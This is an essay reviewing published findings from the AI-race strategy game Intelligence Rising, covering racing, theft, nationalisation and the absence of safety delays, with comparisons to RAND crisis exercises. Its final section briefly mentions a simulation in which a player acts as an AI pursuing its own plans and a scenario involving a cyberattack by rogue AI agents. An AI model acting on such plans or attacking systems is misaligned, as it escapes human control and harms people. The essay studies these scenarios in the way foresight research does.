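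The facilitators had a form to fill in after each game, and completed it for 17 of the 43. It covered the main events from the early turns to the ending, and asked the facilitator to rank how prominent eleven themes had been, such as espionage, military threats and competition for researchers. They also wrote reports to clients for about a quarter of the games. Alexander Saeri, a fourth author who was not a facilitator, gave each of the three facilitators the forms from their own games as a reminder. Each then listed answers to the questions separately, and Saeri led a session in which they grouped the answers and named the groups.

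Writing the lists separately was sensible, but the method relies heavily on memory. There were no forms for 26 of the games, some of which had been played nearly four years earlier. As the facilitators acknowledge, they had also been sharing lessons throughout that period, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be.

### The recurring patterns

Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly describe frequency in words, and an outsider can't tell whether "quite a few" means eight games or twenty:

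| Pattern | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies race each other when all research is public | Almost always |
| Governments race through companies they fund or support | Most games |
| Governments race directly, often after nationalising companies | A large minority |
| Teams steal AI models or research secrets | Among the most common events in all games |
| The runner-up attacks the leader to stop it reaching RTAI | Quite a few games |
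| Teams agree to slow down or develop RTAI jointly | Few games, and defection is common |
| China invades Taiwan for its chip factories | About a third of the most recent games |
| Somebody uses nuclear weapons | A few games |
| A team delays deploying RTAI over imminent safety concerns | Never |

Companies spend a lot of time persuading both governments, including the rival one, that AI safety matters. They also try to get governments to fund it, while putting most of their own research capacity into reaching the next level of technology.

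Blocs usually form along national lines. The players for China and its company often spent most of their turns around the same table, although nobody had told them to. The US government has to work harder for its companies' support and often offers favourable regulation in return. American companies also deceive their government much more often than Chinese ones do. When the US government does partner with a company, the company often keeps the final say over deploying RTAI while the government provides military protection.

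Espionage matters most towards the end of a game. Surprisingly often, one bloc leads in AI research and the other in cyber power, so a single successful theft can wipe out the first bloc's lead. The facilitators found that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up military force. They think this may be because a team can build cyber power in secret, while armies grow in public.

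Taiwan comes up often but seldom decides the game. An invasion or blockade reduces the supply of chips, which sets the American companies back, sometimes significantly. It slows AI development without stopping it and leaves the two sides more hostile.

Governments tended to react late. Some players were still working on misinformation and data governance when companies were automating jobs on a large scale or pursuing RTAI. In some games, a government took strong action on AI safety early and then moved on to other goals, and stability nearly always fell as a result. The paper's example is the drop from 7 to 2 or 3 by turn four, but it gives no average for all the games.

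### Nobody chose to wait

No team in the 43 games delayed deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of the players already knew about the risks of AI, and some had spent the game warning everyone else about them. Faulty memory is less likely to have distorted this finding than most of the others, because a facilitator would probably remember a team that waited.

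The rules give players good reasons to go ahead, though. Suppose a team believes that its system is 70% likely to be safe and that another turn of research would raise this to 90%. Suppose also that there is a 40% chance of a rival deploying a 70%-safe system first, which would end the game. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

| Choice | Chance that the world is safe | Chance that this team wins |
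|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 70% | 70% |
| Wait one turn | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 82% | 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% |

A player who cares most about the world should wait, but waiting on the last turn means giving up any chance of winning with RTAI, so a player who wants to win should deploy it. After four hours of play, people presumably also want to see what happens, and a bad dice roll does no real harm.

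Like the players, real executives would fear coming second, but they would have no fixed last turn, and their own lives might be at stake. The finding is good evidence that people who care about safety can set it aside when the rules reward being first, but much weaker evidence about what a particular company would do, especially if its staff or regulators could object.

In some games, players paused AI development before anyone had reached artificial general intelligence or comprehensive AI services, which left time to verify safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that such caution often prevented catastrophe, but concede that it may be less realistic. It also helped when governments shared research, worked together on safety or adopted common regulation.

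An early pause is probably easier because no team yet has a finished system to give up. In the smaller set of games that Avin and colleagues described in 2020, agreements were also easier to reach when cooperation began early, or when players saw a common threat such as a major accident. But cooperative players may be more likely both to pause and to do well in other ways. The facilitator also takes safety research into account before the final roll, so the benefit of a pause is partly built into the game.

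### How the facilitators changed their minds

Running the game made the facilitators considerably more worried about war. A country that is behind may see its rival's RTAI as a threat to its existence and feel justified in attacking. They had frequently seen the losing side start a conflict to stop the other side's values from dominating the world, which undid strong safety work.

They now think that a good outcome often requires an agreement in which democratic and non-democratic states guarantee each other's autonomy. Such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. China, for example, could promise to let Western states develop their own RTAI, then break the promise once it reached RTAI first. They propose building technical restrictions into the AI systems themselves and having outsiders check that the restrictions are there. But they know of no precedent for the level of cooperation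 this would require, because rival governments would have to open up their most sensitive technology to each other.

The facilitators also became more accepting of China "winning" the race, though they live in the UK and the US and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values. They think a Chinese victory that left Western countries autonomous would be far better than a global catastrophe. In their experience, players portray the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, and companies as less responsible than either government.

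Another change is hard to reconcile with the game's educational purpose. The facilitators concluded that giving governments and developers more information, or lobbying them, is not enough, and that their incentives have to change. If so, teaching an executive about the dangers of racing may achieve little unless the game also leads someone to change the executive's incentives.

Their main recommendations are:

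- Decision-makers should expect surprises and allow for a lot of uncertainty, even when planning only a few years ahead.
- Governments and companies that support AI safety should start by agreeing on the risks they share and work towards binding agreements with technical verification.
- Governments should consider whether strict regulation is needed before there is a scientific consensus or clear evidence of harm, and whether it should also cover chip makers and state AI projects.
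- Governments should examine nationalisation early, with safeguards and attention to companies' concerns, so that nobody has to improvise it in a crisis.

### Rules, imagination and free choice

**Late governments.** The rules explain more of this pattern than of any other, since the designers meant companies to outpace passive governments. A government team also gets only two actions every two years, while a real government can work on many problems at once. Players still chose their actions, and they often used them to seek national advantage or to address problems that had already appeared. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that players struggled to invent good regulation, and they conclude that governments should consult outside experts early. That advice is sensible, but a few people running out of ideas in half an hour is weak evidence of how a whole civil service would perform.

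**Racing.** The designers also encouraged racing by making research talent scarce. Avin and colleagues explain that this was meant to create competition, which they hoped would push players towards creative solutions. But in almost all of the early structured games, players kept pursuing more advanced AI with everything they could spare, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had caused harm. The designers had not yet formalised the conditions for winning, so those conditions can't fully explain the racing. This is some of the better evidence that players arrive with an urge to race, though there were few of these games and the same people ran them.

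When a facilitator privately asks each team whether it will comply with a treaty or defect, even players who had never thought of cheating have to consider it. Players still decide for themselves, and usually at least one team with strong AI research cheats. The temptation seems real, but the rate of cheating in the games is not a reliable forecast.

Runner-up teams also choose freely whether to attack, but a team that is about to lose the game has nothing left to protect. A country that falls behind in AI still has a population and an economy that a war could destroy, so the game may well exaggerate how often such attacks would happen. The facilitators' worry is still reasonable, because even a small chance of nuclear war matters.

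The least reliable finding is that China is careful and steady. Only the US team faces elections and extra dice rolls for nationalisation, so the rules explain some of the difference in stability. The rest comes largely from how American and European players imagine Chinese leaders. The facilitators found that many of these players were less comfortable in Chinese roles, and they doubt that feeling confident in a role makes anyone's portrayal accurate. Even American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to one of the other.

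The finding may therefore mainly show how Western players who know about AI risk act when they control a powerful government that never faces an election. The facilitators' new attitude to China combines the view that living alongside a dominant China would be better than extinction with the claim that China would take AI safety seriously. The first is a value judgement that needs no support from the game, but the game provides very little evidence for the second.

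The advice on nationalisation has a similar weakness. In the authors' experience, nationalisation solves the coordination problem most effectively, especially alongside international agreements, but this happened in only a few games, and facilitators had made it easier for China. That evidence is a poor basis for nationalising an AI company, but it could justify planning how a government would do it, which is all the authors recommend.

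In the games, a change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually very disruptive to existing agreements. Gruetzemacher told Axios in March 2025 that race conditions were "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States", and that this was happening in the real world at the time. The designers chose to include elections, but players decided how far a new president would depart from the previous one's policy, and their portrayals varied widely.

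Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. The same three people designed the game, ran it and wrote up the results, and they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They accept that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They would like other teams to build their own AI games and compare results, especially outside Europe and North America.

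### Was the game's timeline too fast?

In 2020, Avin and colleagues listed the game's rapid technological progress as a limitation. By 2024, the facilitators thought that this deliberately fast pace had been more accurate than the slower one they had considered realistic. They did not publish a list of which advances arrived when, so their judgment is a general impression, not a scored forecast. But it fits a 2022 forecasting tournament they cite, in which experts and professional forecasters underestimated how well AI would perform by 2024 and 2025.

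Events since then have mostly supported the faster pace. A game that started in 2020 would be in its fourth turn now, in December 2026. Automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, a capability on the technology tree, is already in practical use. AI is also speeding up AI research, as the authors expected.

AI has not yet changed society on the scale that RTAI implies. A game that began in 2020 and lasted four to seven rounds would end between 2028 and 2034, so the last part of the timeline is still untested.

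The designers were less successful at predicting which companies would matter. They built the game around giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft and treated start-ups as outside shocks. By 2024 they saw that smaller firms were producing the best systems, but were unsure whether those firms could keep competing without large partners.

A realistic pace weakens one objection to the political findings, though it doesn't make them right. In 2020, a critic could have blamed the governments' late reactions on the game's impossibly fast pace, but that is harder to argue now.

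### What other teams have found

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, runs its own exercise, in which one player takes the part of the AI and each 30-minute round covers a few months instead of two years. Adler's *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk* describes playing the AI, which becomes steadily more capable, including at training its successors. The player can pursue the AI's own plans throughout the game, whereas in Intelligence Rising the danger from an unsafe system depends mainly on one roll at the end. But Adler points out that a human player's plans are probably not as good as anything a superintelligence would devise.

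*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, bears more directly on racing. It summarises six runs of an exercise in which participants advise the US president. They first learn that China is starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks for government help, saying it has already reached AGI.

RAND's participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. This supports the facilitators' view that teams race because of the prize they expect. But RAND's participants were divided, while every Intelligence Rising team that could deploy RTAI did so despite its safety concerns. The victory conditions could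 explain part of the difference, since RAND's participants were all on the American side and had no rival team to beat. RAND also told them at the start that China was racing, so the exercise can't show whether they would have started a race themselves.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a second RAND exercise, which began with a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so they thought it very important to identify the attacker quickly. A real government that suspected sabotage of its AI programme might also struggle to identify the attacker, and could retaliate against the wrong country.

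*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten RAND exercises on AI-generated biological threats. The 119 participants were senior government officials, analysts and subject experts, whom Intelligence Rising has rarely been shown to reach. Their presence should make the discussions more realistic, although Girven, writing about the series, says its goal is preparedness, not prediction. In the exercises, participants advised a government on how to respond to a crisis. They did not have to decide whether to deploy their own AGI, so the exercises do not test the finding that nobody waits.
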